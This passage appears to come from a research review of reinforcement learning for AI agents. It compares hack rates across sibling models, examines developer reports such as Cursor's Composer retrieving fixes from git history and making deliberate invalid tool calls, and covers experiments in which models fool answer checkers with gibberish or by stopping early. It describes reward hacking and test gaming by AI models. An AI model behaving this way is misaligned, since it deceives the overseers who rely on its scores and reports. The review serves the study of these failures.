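Each step also has a hard version, which has the same opportunities for hacking but more data, more distractions and tighter limits on time and memory. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest solution rises from 12 to 23.

All 13 models hacked more often on the hard versions than on the standard ones. V3's hack rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. The gap between the two widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio shrank: R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's on the standard versions and about 6 times on the hard ones. V3's training made hacking rare mainly where tasks were fairly easy to solve honestly. Testing only the standard versions would therefore have made V3 look safer than it is on difficult work.

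Across all models, hacking also increased sharply when chains reached five steps, the shortest length that includes a step the agent can't check. This pattern is less reliable for individual models, because each attempted only five chains of each length, so a single hack changes a model's rate by 20 percentage points.

Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit. The new version moved the grader's files out of reach, restricted what the agent could read, checked that each step had been done, and varied file names and intermediate results. The average hack rate of the 13 models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grader was the most effective measure, lowering the hack rate to 3.8% on its own.

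The starting figure of 6.5% also does not match the 13 rates on standard tasks, which average 4.6%. Including the hard versions would raise that average, but it should also lower the success rate, and 83.2% is almost exactly the average success rate on the standard tasks alone. The fall is large whether it starts from 6.5% or 4.6%.

Thaman does not give separate hacking rates for the siblings in the protected environment. If every model made the same number of attempts, R1-Zero's rate there was at most about 11%, even if no other model hacked. Its true rate was probably much lower, in which case any gap between the siblings would be small.

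*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of commercial models by the company Scale AI, found an even stronger dependence on the test. It examined successful attempts on several benchmarks and counted the tasks that a model had passed by hacking. Of the 36 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro that two successive Anthropic models both passed, Claude Fable 5 passed 67% by hacking and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 11% that way. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the shares were 1.5% and 3.0%, a difference of one task. A major reason for the high rates on SWE-Bench Pro was that agents could find reference solutions in the code's history.

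The audit does not establish whether the two models share a base, and the test conditions were not matched, so this is not a sibling comparison. It still shows how much a ranking by hack rate can depend on the openings a benchmark leaves for hacking. Luo and colleagues also point out a problem with counting hacks only among successful attempts. A model that stops hacking a task may fail it instead, and the task then drops out of the calculation. Thaman avoids this by counting hacks among all attempts.

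### Search agents with poor documents

In *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) tested how search agents respond to bad documents. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes one document for each query, which let them make the documents irrelevant, false or visibly untrustworthy while keeping everything else the same. Each of the 12 systems answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires facts from a few Wikipedia passages, and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires much longer searches. Agents could make up to 100 searches per question.

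Two pairs of the agents share a base model. Search-R1 and ASearcher are built on the 7B version of Qwen2.5, and SpiqaDR and AutoRefine on the 3B version. The table shows how their runs ended when every document was good and when every document was irrelevant. Each row covers 400 runs.

| Agent | Documents | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer | No valid answer | Reached 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
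| Search-R1 (7B) | good | 80.2% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | irrelevant | 14.5% | 79.2% | 0% | 0% | 6.2% |
| ASearcher (7B) | good | 16.5% | 41.5% | 0% | 42.0% | 0% |
| | irrelevant | 7.0% | 42.8% | 0.5% | 49.8% | 0% |
| SpiqaDR (3B) | good | 61.0% | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| | irrelevant | 4.5% | 52.2% | 38.0% | 0% | 5.2% |
| AutoRefine (3B) | good | 67.4% | 14.4% | 0% | 18.2% | 0% |
| | irrelevant | 7.1% | 31.1% | 0% | 61.9% | 0% |

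When given irrelevant documents, SpiqaDR declined to answer in 38% of runs, while AutoRefine, which shares its base model, never declined. SpiqaDR usually noted in its written reasoning that the documents were irrelevant, but AutoRefine almost never did, although its developers had trained it to summarise and filter what it finds before continuing.

SpiqaDR's starting checkpoint explains its caution better than its RL does. SpiqaDR began from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, while AutoRefine, judging by its name, began from the base model. Rousseau and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without any search training. Their reliability score gives credit for correct answers and, when the documents are bad, for ending a run without an answer, either by declining or by using up the searches. Subtracting the correct answers leaves about 22% for the model without search training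 and 24% for SpiqaDR, averaged over the three kinds of bad document. SpiqaDR's reward gave no credit for declining to answer, so its RL most likely left an existing tendency in place.

Resource use per run did change. Rousseau and colleagues measured it in units, counting each generated token as 1, each input token as 0.25 and each search as 500. With good documents, SpiqaDR was about as accurate as the untrained model (61% and 60%) but used an average of 1,700 units per run, compared with 1,000. With bad documents, SpiqaDR used 4,500 units and the untrained model used 2,600. SpiqaDR evidently wrote, read or searched more, but the combined measure does not show which. Its reward compared each answer with a detailed reference answer, which may have encouraged longer answers.

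### Few searches and runaway searches

Most of the open agents made few searches regardless of document quality. The exceptions were SpiqaDR and Search-R1, which searched more on HotpotQA when every document was irrelevant. Other agents built on the same base model changed little. AutoRefine's average cost stayed at 1,100 units whether the documents were good or bad, enough for only about two searches per run.

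A small number of runaway runs account for much of the increase in Search-R1's cost. Twenty-five runs (6.2%) reached the limit, making 2,500 searches between them. At 500 units per search, this adds about 1,040 units per run when averaged over the 1,200 runs with bad documents. The average cost rose by 2,400 units, so these 25 runs account for over 40% of the rise even before their tokens are counted. For SpiqaDR, the corresponding share is about 30%. An average search count could therefore make either agent look generally more persistent when most of its runs had changed much less.

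More searching could not have helped, because the simulator never returned a relevant document. Declining to answer was the sensible response, and no user would want the persistence of an agent that continued to the hundredth search. On a real search engine, where the next query might succeed, that persistence could be useful.

The 7B pair is harder to interpret. ASearcher failed to produce a valid answer in 42% of runs even with good documents, which suggests a mismatch between the model and the test software, so some of its short runs may be formatting failures. Search-R1 almost never declined to answer, whereas the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave no answer in about 13% of its runs with bad documents. Search-R1's reward for correct answers may have removed that tendency. But *DeepStress* does not specify whether Search-R1 started from the instruction-tuned model or the base model, which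 may never have had the tendency.

The software around the agents differed too. AutoRefine's software gave it one last chance to answer after the hundredth search, so a run that reached the limit could still end in an answer and would not appear in the last column. AutoRefine's cost was low, so this can have affected few runs. SpiqaDR always chose its most probable next token, while the other three agents sampled at random.

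Such details can matter more than the recipe. Rousseau and colleagues ran another agent, DR-Tulu, both normally and with software that cut off its reasoning as soon as it began, using the same weights. With good documents, 1.0% of the normal version's runs reached 100 searches, compared with 21.1% for the version without reasoning. That 20-point difference is larger than any in the last column of the table. The share for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also rose, from 0% to 32%, when the testers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

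### Search agents with 32 billion parameters

In *T-Search*, Tsymboi, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compared larger released agents on seven sets of search questions in English and Russian. All the agents searched the same document collections with the same search model. For agents that normally write an answer, they measured trajectory recall, the share of the necessary documents or passages that appeared anywhere in the agent's search results. An agent whose searches returned three of the six documents needed for a question would score 50%, whether or not it answered correctly.

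| Agent | Average trajectory recall | Limits during the test |
|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-32B | 36.9% | 40 calls |
| WebDancer-32B | 33.2% | 50 model calls, 10 results per search |
| WebShaper-32B | 33.0% | same as WebDancer |
| Search-R1-32B | 14.1% | 4 searches, 3 results per search |

Tsymboi and colleagues state that the Search-R1 model was built on Qwen2.5-32B. They do not give a starting checkpoint for WebSailor or WebDancer, so it is unconfirmed whether these agents share a base with Search-R1.

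Even if the models shared a base, their recall figures would be poor evidence of persistence, because Search-R1 could see at most 12 results per question, while WebDancer could see several hundred. On one of the Russian sets, a question has about six relevant documents on average, so Search-R1 would have needed half of its results to be relevant to find them all. This limit would restrict the recall of even a very persistent agent, though poor queries might also have contributed to Search-R1's low recall.

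Recall also depends on how well an agent searches, since two good queries can find everything that 40 bad ones may miss. WebDancer had a higher call limit than WebSailor but a lower average recall. It did better than WebSailor on both the English and Russian versions of SealQA, one of the question sets, so their ranking depends on the questions. WebDancer and WebShaper, which ran with the same software and limits, had almost identical average recall.

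Both comparisons include Search-R1, but in different sizes. The 7B version could make up to 100 searches in *DeepStress* and sometimes used them all. The 32B version had to stop after four in *T-Search*, so it is unknown how long it would have continued.

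## Developers' reports on retraining a shared base

A developer that retrains an open model knows much that an outside tester has to guess, including the starting checkpoint, the reward and what went wrong in training. It also decides how much of this to publish, and it usually has a product or reputation to promote. Cursor, Prime Intellect and the Allen Institute for AI have each described in detail how they applied RL to an open model. All three report accuracy, but only Cursor describes reward hacking in these models, and its accounts of training include examples but not how often it occurred.

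| | Composer 2 and 2.5 | INTELLECT-3 | Olmo 3 RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Cursor | Prime Intellect | Allen Institute for AI |
| Shared model | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | Olmo 3 Base (7B) |
| Training before RL | more pretraining, short SFT | two rounds of SFT | none |
| RL tasks | software work in Cursor's harness | mathematics, science, code, logic, web research, software repair | mathematics, code, instruction following, chat, or a mix |
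| What outsiders can inspect | a description of the reward, without its weights | the model, environments and training software | the models, software and all training data, including pretraining |

### Composer 2 and its base

Cursor considered three open models as a starting point for Composer 2: Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It compared their knowledge rather than their performance as coding agents. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that RL can change agent performance drastically, so early scores are a poor guide to the finished model. Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2% on a set of coding questions, compared with 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, although DeepSeek did better on the other two tests. Cursor evidently expects much of an agent's knowledge to come from the base model and much of its way of working to come from RL. It does not report training all three models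 with the same recipe, which would have tested that belief.

Before any RL, Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further on data dominated by code, then on longer inputs, and then briefly with SFT. To test whether the extra pretraining helps RL, Cursor trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model with different amounts of it, then gave each the same SFT and RL. The better a checkpoint predicted Cursor's own code before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. Some of Composer 2's advantage over Kimi K2.5 may therefore come from the extra pretraining. However, the experiment had only three checkpoints, and Cursor reports their reward but not their verbosity, persistence or hacking.

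Cursor ran the RL in the same harness its customers use, with a few deliberate differences, such as stricter checks on tool calls. Later in training, it gave the model more of the tasks that had taken many turns or many thinking tokens. It also trained the model to keep working past its input limit by writing a summary when the record of a session grows too long and continuing from it. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the rest of the model's output. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model can read 200,000 tokens at once but sessions in training ran to millions. Without the summaries, even a very persistent agent would have to stop much sooner.

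The penalty for effort pushes in the opposite direction, and its effect is strongest on short jobs. With invented settings of k = 1 and q = 0.5 in its formula, five more units of effort add 2.0 to the penalty on a job that has already taken 3 units, but only 0.49 on a job that has taken 99. Cursor found that the model learned efficient habits from the penalty, such as making several tool calls at once, so a lower turn count after this training doesn't necessarily mean that the agent gives up sooner.

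The reward also produced habits that Cursor did not want. During training, the model began to write long chains of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal tool. Cursor watched for such changes and added rewards to counter them. Reasoning in comments could have reduced the effort penalty if thinking tokens were penalised more heavily than tokens in tool calls, but Cursor does not identify the cause. It also does not publish k, q or the weights on the different kinds of effort, and Cassano declined to discuss the reward signal in the interview.

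Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on three common tests:

| Test | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figure | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Composer 2, Cursor's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | none | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.0% | 65.1% | 73.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 50.8% | 47.3% | 61.7% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software repairs in several programming languages, Composer 2 beats Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's harness, but by only 0.7 points when compared with Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5. Only Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness, so most of the 8.6 points may reflect familiarity with the tools. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 leads by 10.9 points even against Moonshot's figure, which is harder to explain this way. The largest gain is on CursorBench, but its tasks come from Cursor's own engineers and involve short, vague requests and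 large code changes, the kind of work Cursor trained the model for. Moonshot has no CursorBench figure for comparison.

The table omits Moonshot's later Kimi K2.6, so readers can't use it to compare Cursor's training with Moonshot's further work on the same family. It also contains little information about behaviour. Cursor describes Composer 2's runs as comparable in length to those of other models, but this does not establish whether Cursor's training made Kimi K2.5 more or less verbose.

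### Text feedback in Composer 2.5

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a new way of correcting a single mistake in a long run. Ordinary RL does this badly because one mistake hardly affects the final reward, for example when an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of good calls.

Cursor's method goes back to the turn where the model made a mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. It then compares the model's token probabilities with and without the hint. If the model has a 30% chance of naming a tool that isn't available without the hint and a 2% chance with it, an extra term in the loss moves the 30% towards the 2% for that turn only. The usual RL still applies to the whole run. After enough corrections, the model should avoid the mistake without a hint.

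The same model provides both sets of probabilities, so the method can only teach what the model already does when given a hint, and in that sense it still depends on the base. But the developer chooses which turns to correct and what the hints say, and Cursor used hints to correct coding style and communication as well as tool errors. Differences in tone between Composer 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 may therefore reflect Cursor's preferences quite directly.

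Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are more closely related to each other than either is to Kimi K2.5, because Cursor trained both from the same weights. However, Cursor made several changes at once for Composer 2.5, adding text feedback, more complex environments and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor describes Composer 2.5 as better at sustained work on long tasks and at matching its effort to the job, but does not say how much each change contributed.

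### The hacks that Cursor found

During training, Composer 2.5 found ways to exploit some of the new synthetic tasks. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to write it again, and the original tests grade the result. Composer 2.5 once found a leftover cache from a type-checking program and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. Another time, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an interface. These were hacks because the model was supposed to work out the missing code, and it recovered parts of the answer from leftover files instead, though either might count as resourceful on an ordinary job. Cursor found the cases with monitoring agents but does not say how common they were or whether it removed the behaviour.

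Cursor also trains on the reactions of real users, and this produced two hacks that resemble giving up. In one, described by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Composer learned to make an invalid tool call on purpose when it was likely to fail, because Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. If, hypothetically, success earned +1 and failure −1, an attempt with a 30% chance of success would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded attempt would be worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

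In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because code it hadn't written could not lower its reward. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Someone who measured only persistence would have concluded that the agent had become cautious or lazy, when it was avoiding a penalty. Jackson and colleagues do not name the base model, so these cases show how a reward can change an agent's behaviour but not how agents built on Kimi K2.5 differ.

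Cursor's tests of the finished Composer 2.5 come closest to measuring hacking. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain ran it on software repairs from public projects, first in a standard environment and then in a strict one that hid the project's history and blocked almost all internet access, so that the agent could not look up the original fix. Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Pro, the largest fall in the study, and from 79.2% to 71.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual. In one run, Composer 2.5 found the commit with the fix in the project's history and applied it directly.

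The fall in an agent's score in the strict environment can differ from its hack rate. Jain used another model to classify attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the fix. Opus had solved 87.1% of the tasks, so it retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14.1 points in the strict environment. It could evidently solve many of those tasks without looking anything up. Composer 2.5's true hack rate could likewise be well above 20.7%, but Jain gives no such figure for it. On the other hand, some of the fall may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation.

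Jain did not test any Kimi model, so it is unclear whether Cursor's training caused the behaviour. Training on tasks with leftover answers might well teach an agent to search for them, but Kimi K2.5 might already have done this before Cursor's training. Its weights are public, so anyone could check by running it in both environments. The result would also help interpret Composer 2's 8.6-point lead over Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. That lead is about as large as Composer 2.5's fall on the same benchmark, and much of it could come from a difference in how often Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 look up fixes.

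Jain adds that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Persistence and hacking may therefore be linked, since an agent that has run out of legitimate approaches but has been told not to stop has more reason to look for another way to pass.

### INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air

Prime Intellect discloses much more about its reward. INTELLECT-3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air both descend from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, and neither developer had to start from the other's finished agent. Senghaas and colleagues describe INTELLECT-3's training tasks and graders one by one:

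| Tasks | Problems for RL | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21,200 | a correct final answer, according to a rule or a second model |
| Science | 29,300 | a correct final answer, according to a rule or a second model |
| Code | 8,600 | a program that passes up to 15 tests |
| Logic | 11,600 | a correct solution to one of 29 kinds of puzzle |
| Web research | 2,200 | a correct answer after using search tools |
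| Software repair | not stated | the right tests in the project change from failing to passing |

They describe GLM-4.5-Air only as Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base, so they are comparing a recipe they describe in full with one they do not describe.

The first round of INTELLECT-3's SFT used about 217 billion tokens of examples, most of them reasoning transcripts from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. The second round added examples of tool use and software repair, some of which also came from R1. The published totals for the first round give averages of about 39,000 tokens per mathematics example, 50,000 per coding example and 9,000 per general chat example. The average for science is 103,000, more than the 65,000 tokens the model could take in during that round, so Prime Intellect either cut some examples short or miscounted. Even if the averages are too high, the model learned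 from very long answers before RL began.

Prime Intellect also removed the option of a quick reply, so INTELLECT-3 always reasons before it answers, and users can't adjust how much. The report describes no penalty for length in the RL. Prime Intellect set an optional penalty for repetitive web searches to zero and let a software agent take up to 200 turns. The recipe put hard limits on long runs but, unlike Cursor's, gave the model no incentive to finish early. At one point the software agent was writing needlessly long text in the tool call that ended its run. Prime Intellect fixed this by giving it a different tool, without changing the reward.

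Two details of the grading could allow hacking. In mathematics, a second model checks only the answers that the rule has rejected. This recovers correct answers written in an unusual form, but it also gives wrong answers a second chance to pass. In the coding and software tasks, Prime Intellect leaves an attempt out of training if its isolated environment fails. This makes sense when the hardware is at fault, but if an agent could cause the failure itself, it could keep attempts out of training, as Composer did with broken tool calls. Senghaas and colleagues don't report seeing either problem or testing for it.

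INTELLECT-3 scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on all six published tests:

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 90.8% | 84.6% | 6.2 points |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0% | 82.0% | 6.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.3% | 61.5% | 7.8 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.4% | 73.3% | 1.1 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (mixed subjects) | 14.6% | 13.3% | 1.3 points |
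| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 81.9% | 73.9% | 8.0 points |

Prime Intellect ran the comparison with reasonable care, using Z.ai's own service and recommended settings for GLM-4.5-Air and averaging 32 answers to each AIME problem. Some of the differences are still small, such as the 1.1-point gap on GPQA Diamond, which is about two questions out of 198. The 8-point gap on MMLU-Pro, which has some 12,000 questions, is far too large to be sampling noise. Formatting could account for part of it, though, because the test accepts only an exact match with a letter in a marked box. Prime Intellect trains and tests with the same software, so INTELLECT-3 had more training on that software's conventions.

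None of the six tests involves an agent. INTELLECT-3 trained on web research and software repair, but the published scores don't show whether it became better at either, or whether it works longer than GLM-4.5-Air before stopping. The report gives no token counts for the two models. Prime Intellect did look at response lengths when it found that an outside service was running OpenAI's GPT-OSS with less reasoning than advertised, so comparing the lengths of INTELLECT-3's and GLM-4.5-Air's responses would have taken little extra work.

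The gap in accuracy may also depend on when Prime Intellect stopped training. Rewards and reasoning-test scores were still rising when the run ended, so a longer run with the same tasks and graders might have produced a larger lead.

### Five training sets on one Olmo base

The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models come much closer to a controlled comparison, because they share a developer, a starting checkpoint and an RL algorithm. Ettinger and colleagues trained four of them on one domain each and the fifth on a mix of all four domains.

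Each domain has its own training set and needs its own way of grading. The team also wrote a separate prompt for each domain, choosing the one that gave the base model the best chance of a correct answer in several tries. Simple prompts worked far better than the usual ones with special reasoning tags, because the base had seen few such tags. A difference between the mathematics and code models could therefore come from the problems, the grader or the prompt.

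Olmo's main advantage is that its pretraining data are public. With Qwen, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-4.5-Air-Base, outsiders can't search the pretraining data to find out whether a gain from RL comes partly from recalled answers. The Olmo team removed RL problems that overlapped with the pretraining data or the tests.

It then checked the result by training the base with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. If the model had memorised test answers, even this training might have brought them out, but scores stayed flat or fell. The original gains on these tests are therefore unlikely to come from recalled answers. RL may still have strengthened habits from the base's mid-training, which included written-out reasoning.

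With real rewards, the training reward rose in every domain. The mathematics model improved sharply on AIME 2024 and 2025 in the first few hundred steps and slowly after that. It also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 tries, so RL did more than make it repeat answers it already found easily. Its scores before and after RL were close to those of DAPO, an RL run that used the much larger Qwen2.5-32B and about ten times as many steps. The two runs differ in both base model and recipe, but the comparison suggests that good mid-training can make up for a much smaller model and much less RL.

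The mixed model improved in all of its domains, but less in each than the model trained on that domain alone. Training on chat might interfere with learning mathematics, or the mixed run might have spent less time on each domain. With four equal shares and the same number of steps, each domain would get a quarter of the training it gets in a single-domain run. The published comparison does not separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the domains conflict.

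It also provides little evidence about transfer between tasks. Ettinger and colleagues tested the mathematics model on new mathematics problems, but for code, instruction following and chat they mainly report rewards on the training tasks. A rising reward for code does not show whether the model also became better at mathematics or wordier in conversation. The team has released the models, so other researchers can test this.

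The published RL-Zero comparison of response length varied the base model instead of the training set, running RL for mathematics on two early versions of the base with different mid-training data. The version with too little reasoning data gave responses of about the same length throughout RL, and it did not develop habits such as checking an answer or going back to try another approach. The other version's responses grew longer. A grader that rewards only correct answers can therefore lengthen one model's responses while leaving another's almost unchanged.

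Olmo 3 Instruct, which shares the same base family, shows how much training between the base model and RL can affect the final model. Its preference tuning used pairs of better and worse answers, and the better answer was often much longer. In a fifth of the pairs, the lengths differed by more than about 540 tokens. Models trained on such pairs learn to write at length. The team therefore kept only chat pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens, and the resulting model was considerably more concise. It scored lower on mathematics at first, but after RL it was better than a wordier version that had started with higher scores. The team suggests that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed in RL.

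The team also chose the final Instruct model from finished checkpoints. It ranked them by average score, looked at the length of their answers, and then tried them out informally. When scores were tied, it gave more weight to tests that don't reward long answers. Two groups could follow the same RL recipe and still release models that differ in verbosity because they chose different checkpoints.

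## Experiments that change the grader

A research group that trains its own models can start every run from the same weights and change only what earns the reward. Results from such experiments in 2025 and 2026 suggest that a flaw in a grader changes a model's behaviour only if the model comes across it during training and exploiting it earns more reward than the model's honest attempts at the time. Many flaws don't meet both conditions, so a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how it will work in RL.

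### Rules and models as answer checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often programs that check mathematical answers by fixed rules are wrong. The answers came from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which were correct. GPT-4o's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators. Almost every answer the rule-based checkers accepted was correct, but they rejected some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference answer was π/4.

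The group puts average recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts, at 86%. This figure is for the crudest of the three checkers, which mostly compares strings of characters. The other two, which can interpret mathematical notation, accepted about 92% and 93% of correct answers.

Like Prime Intellect, Huang and colleagues added a language model as a second checker for answers that the rules rejected. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three sets of problems. The table gives the best score from each run, with one run per combination. Mathematics scores are averages over six benchmarks, and science scores are from GPQA Diamond.

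| Second checker | Mathematics (DeepScaleR problems) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1 problems) | Science (WebInstruct problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| None, rules only | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| 1.5B reasoning model | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |
| The same 1.5B model, fine-tuned to check answers | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| general-verifier, fine-tuned by another group | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

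Fine-tuning should have made the 1.5B checker a better grader, because on answers that the rules had rejected it raised recall from 49% to 62% and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, from 68% to 73%. For about 450 steps of the DeepScaleR run, the checker's rewards stayed close to those GPT-4o would have given. Then the training reward jumped, and GPT-4o's fell steeply towards the end of the run. Qwen had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish, which the checker accepted. The 55.6% in the table comes from before the collapse. On the science problems, the training reward ended about 0.2 above GPT-4o's, and even the best checkpoint scored slightly below the untrained model.

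Fine-tuning doesn't always have this result, since general-verifier outperformed the rules on all three sets. Fixed tests also don't make clear why the model exploited one 1.5B checker and not the other. Huang and colleagues tested both with nonsense answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning raised the acceptance rate for a bare symbol from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered it for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%.

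The group suggests that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to exploit the first checker. But the same model found both tricks when it trained against the second, so this explanation is not very convincing. The difference could also come from the prompts, since only the fine-tuned checker was given the original question, or from luck, since there was only one run with each checker. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which ten runs with different seeds trained against the same kind of judge, and five collapsed.

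The most useful results come from xVerify-3B, a discriminative checker. Discriminative checkers give a verdict directly, while generative ones write out their reasoning first. xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of the nonsense answers in any of the six main categories of attack. When Huang and colleagues used it in RL, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the trained model reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepScaleR runs.

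They argue that a checker that writes out its reasoning is easier to attack because an attacker can steer that reasoning. For example, if an answer begins by asserting that it is correct, the checker may go on to agree. Size is unlikely to explain the difference. xVerify-3B is twice as large as the fine-tuned generative checker, but a version with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted the attacks just as well. However, the two checkers were trained on different data, and only one discriminative checker went through RL.

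### Random errors and errors that a model can trigger

Some arithmetic helps to explain why rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting "{". Let ρ₊ be the probability that a checker accepts a wrong answer and ρ₋ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If the errors are random, a wrong answer earns ρ₊ on average and a correct one earns 1 − ρ₋. GRPO compares attempts with each other, so what matters is the difference between the two:

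J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

A checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of correct ones has J = 0.85. Correct answers still earn much more reward than wrong ones, so the model should learn in the right direction but somewhat more slowly.

Training can raise scores even when J is small. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flipped rewards. Some of this tolerance of wrong rewards may be specific to Qwen, since even random rewards raise the scores of certain Qwen models.

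The calculation fails when the error depends on something the model can choose to write. If a checker accepts every answer containing a certain word, a wrong answer with that word earns as much as a correct one, and the model can include the word every time. Egashira and colleagues tested this by planting such triggers in a checker for arithmetic tasks, with results reported by Gupta and Joshi. The model solved 85.6% of problems with a sound checker, but only 0.6% with one that accepted any answer containing "python". When the checker accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

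The loss of accuracy depended on how much more reward the trigger earned, multiplied by how often the model produced it before training. This is close to a direct test of the rule about finding a flaw and gaining reward from it, although simple arithmetic is very different from agent work.

A model trained with flawed tests does not always learn to exploit them. The survey describes an experiment by Zhang that used the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python problems. These tests accept some wrong programs and raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.2 points, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. This is probably because each problem's tests miss different bugs, so RL has no single habit to reinforce, whereas an instruction that overwrites the tests works on every problem.

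### Two process reward models and two hacks

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built two from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the same worked solutions. The supervised version learned from labels that mark the first wrong step in each solution.

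The unsupervised version was trained without labels. The group placed a plus sign after each step before a supposed error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measured the probability the original language model assigned to those signs. It scored about 13 solutions at a time so that each could provide context for the next. The reward model learned to place the errors where the signs were most probable. The two versions were practically equal at choosing the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1%.

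The two reward models produced very different behaviour in RL. The group trained Qwen2.5-7B against each one three times. With the supervised reward model, Qwen collapsed after about 30 steps and wrote little more than blank lines, which earned a reward of about 0.65. With the unsupervised one, hacking began at around step 100 and took a different form. For instance, when asked for the sum of the solutions to |2n − 7| = 3, Qwen correctly split the equation into 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, then stopped without giving an answer and received a reward of 0.99.

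Both hacks make sense because the training method set a solution's reward to approximately its lowest step score. If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the complete solution earns about 0.70, even with a correct answer, while the first step alone earns 0.98. Further steps can lower the reward but never raise it, so the method rewards stopping early.

The supervised reward model gave blank replies a fairly good score, so the model being trained could score fairly well without writing any mathematics. With the unsupervised reward model, it settled on writing only a sensible opening step, which is easy to get right and scored close to the maximum.

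To find out where this difference came from, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third reward model with the supervised method but used labels generated by the unsupervised version. Qwen stopped giving blank replies and instead put its entire solution into a single long step, so the kind of hack seems to depend more on the labels than on how the reward model learned from them. The single long step still defeats step-by-step grading, but it does much less harm because the user gets a worked answer. The group did not identify what in the original labels led to high scores for blank text.

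As with Composer's clarifying questions, someone could mistake the unfinished solutions for a lack of persistence. Checking final answers would have exposed both the unfinished solutions and the blank replies. But adding this check to the reward for 10% of the training problems did not prevent them, perhaps because the process reward was still the only reward on the other 90%. The starting checkpoint also mattered, since two Qwen models specialised in mathematics completed training against the unsupervised reward model with no sign of hacking.

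### Biases planted in a judge

Many tasks have no single correct answer, so a language model often judges each reply against a rubric, a list of criteria a good reply should meet. These judges have biases, but in ordinary training it is hard to separate the effects of one bias from those of another or from real improvement.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases deliberately. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the reply as usual and a second looks for a particular feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

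reward = ordinary score + 0.5 × b
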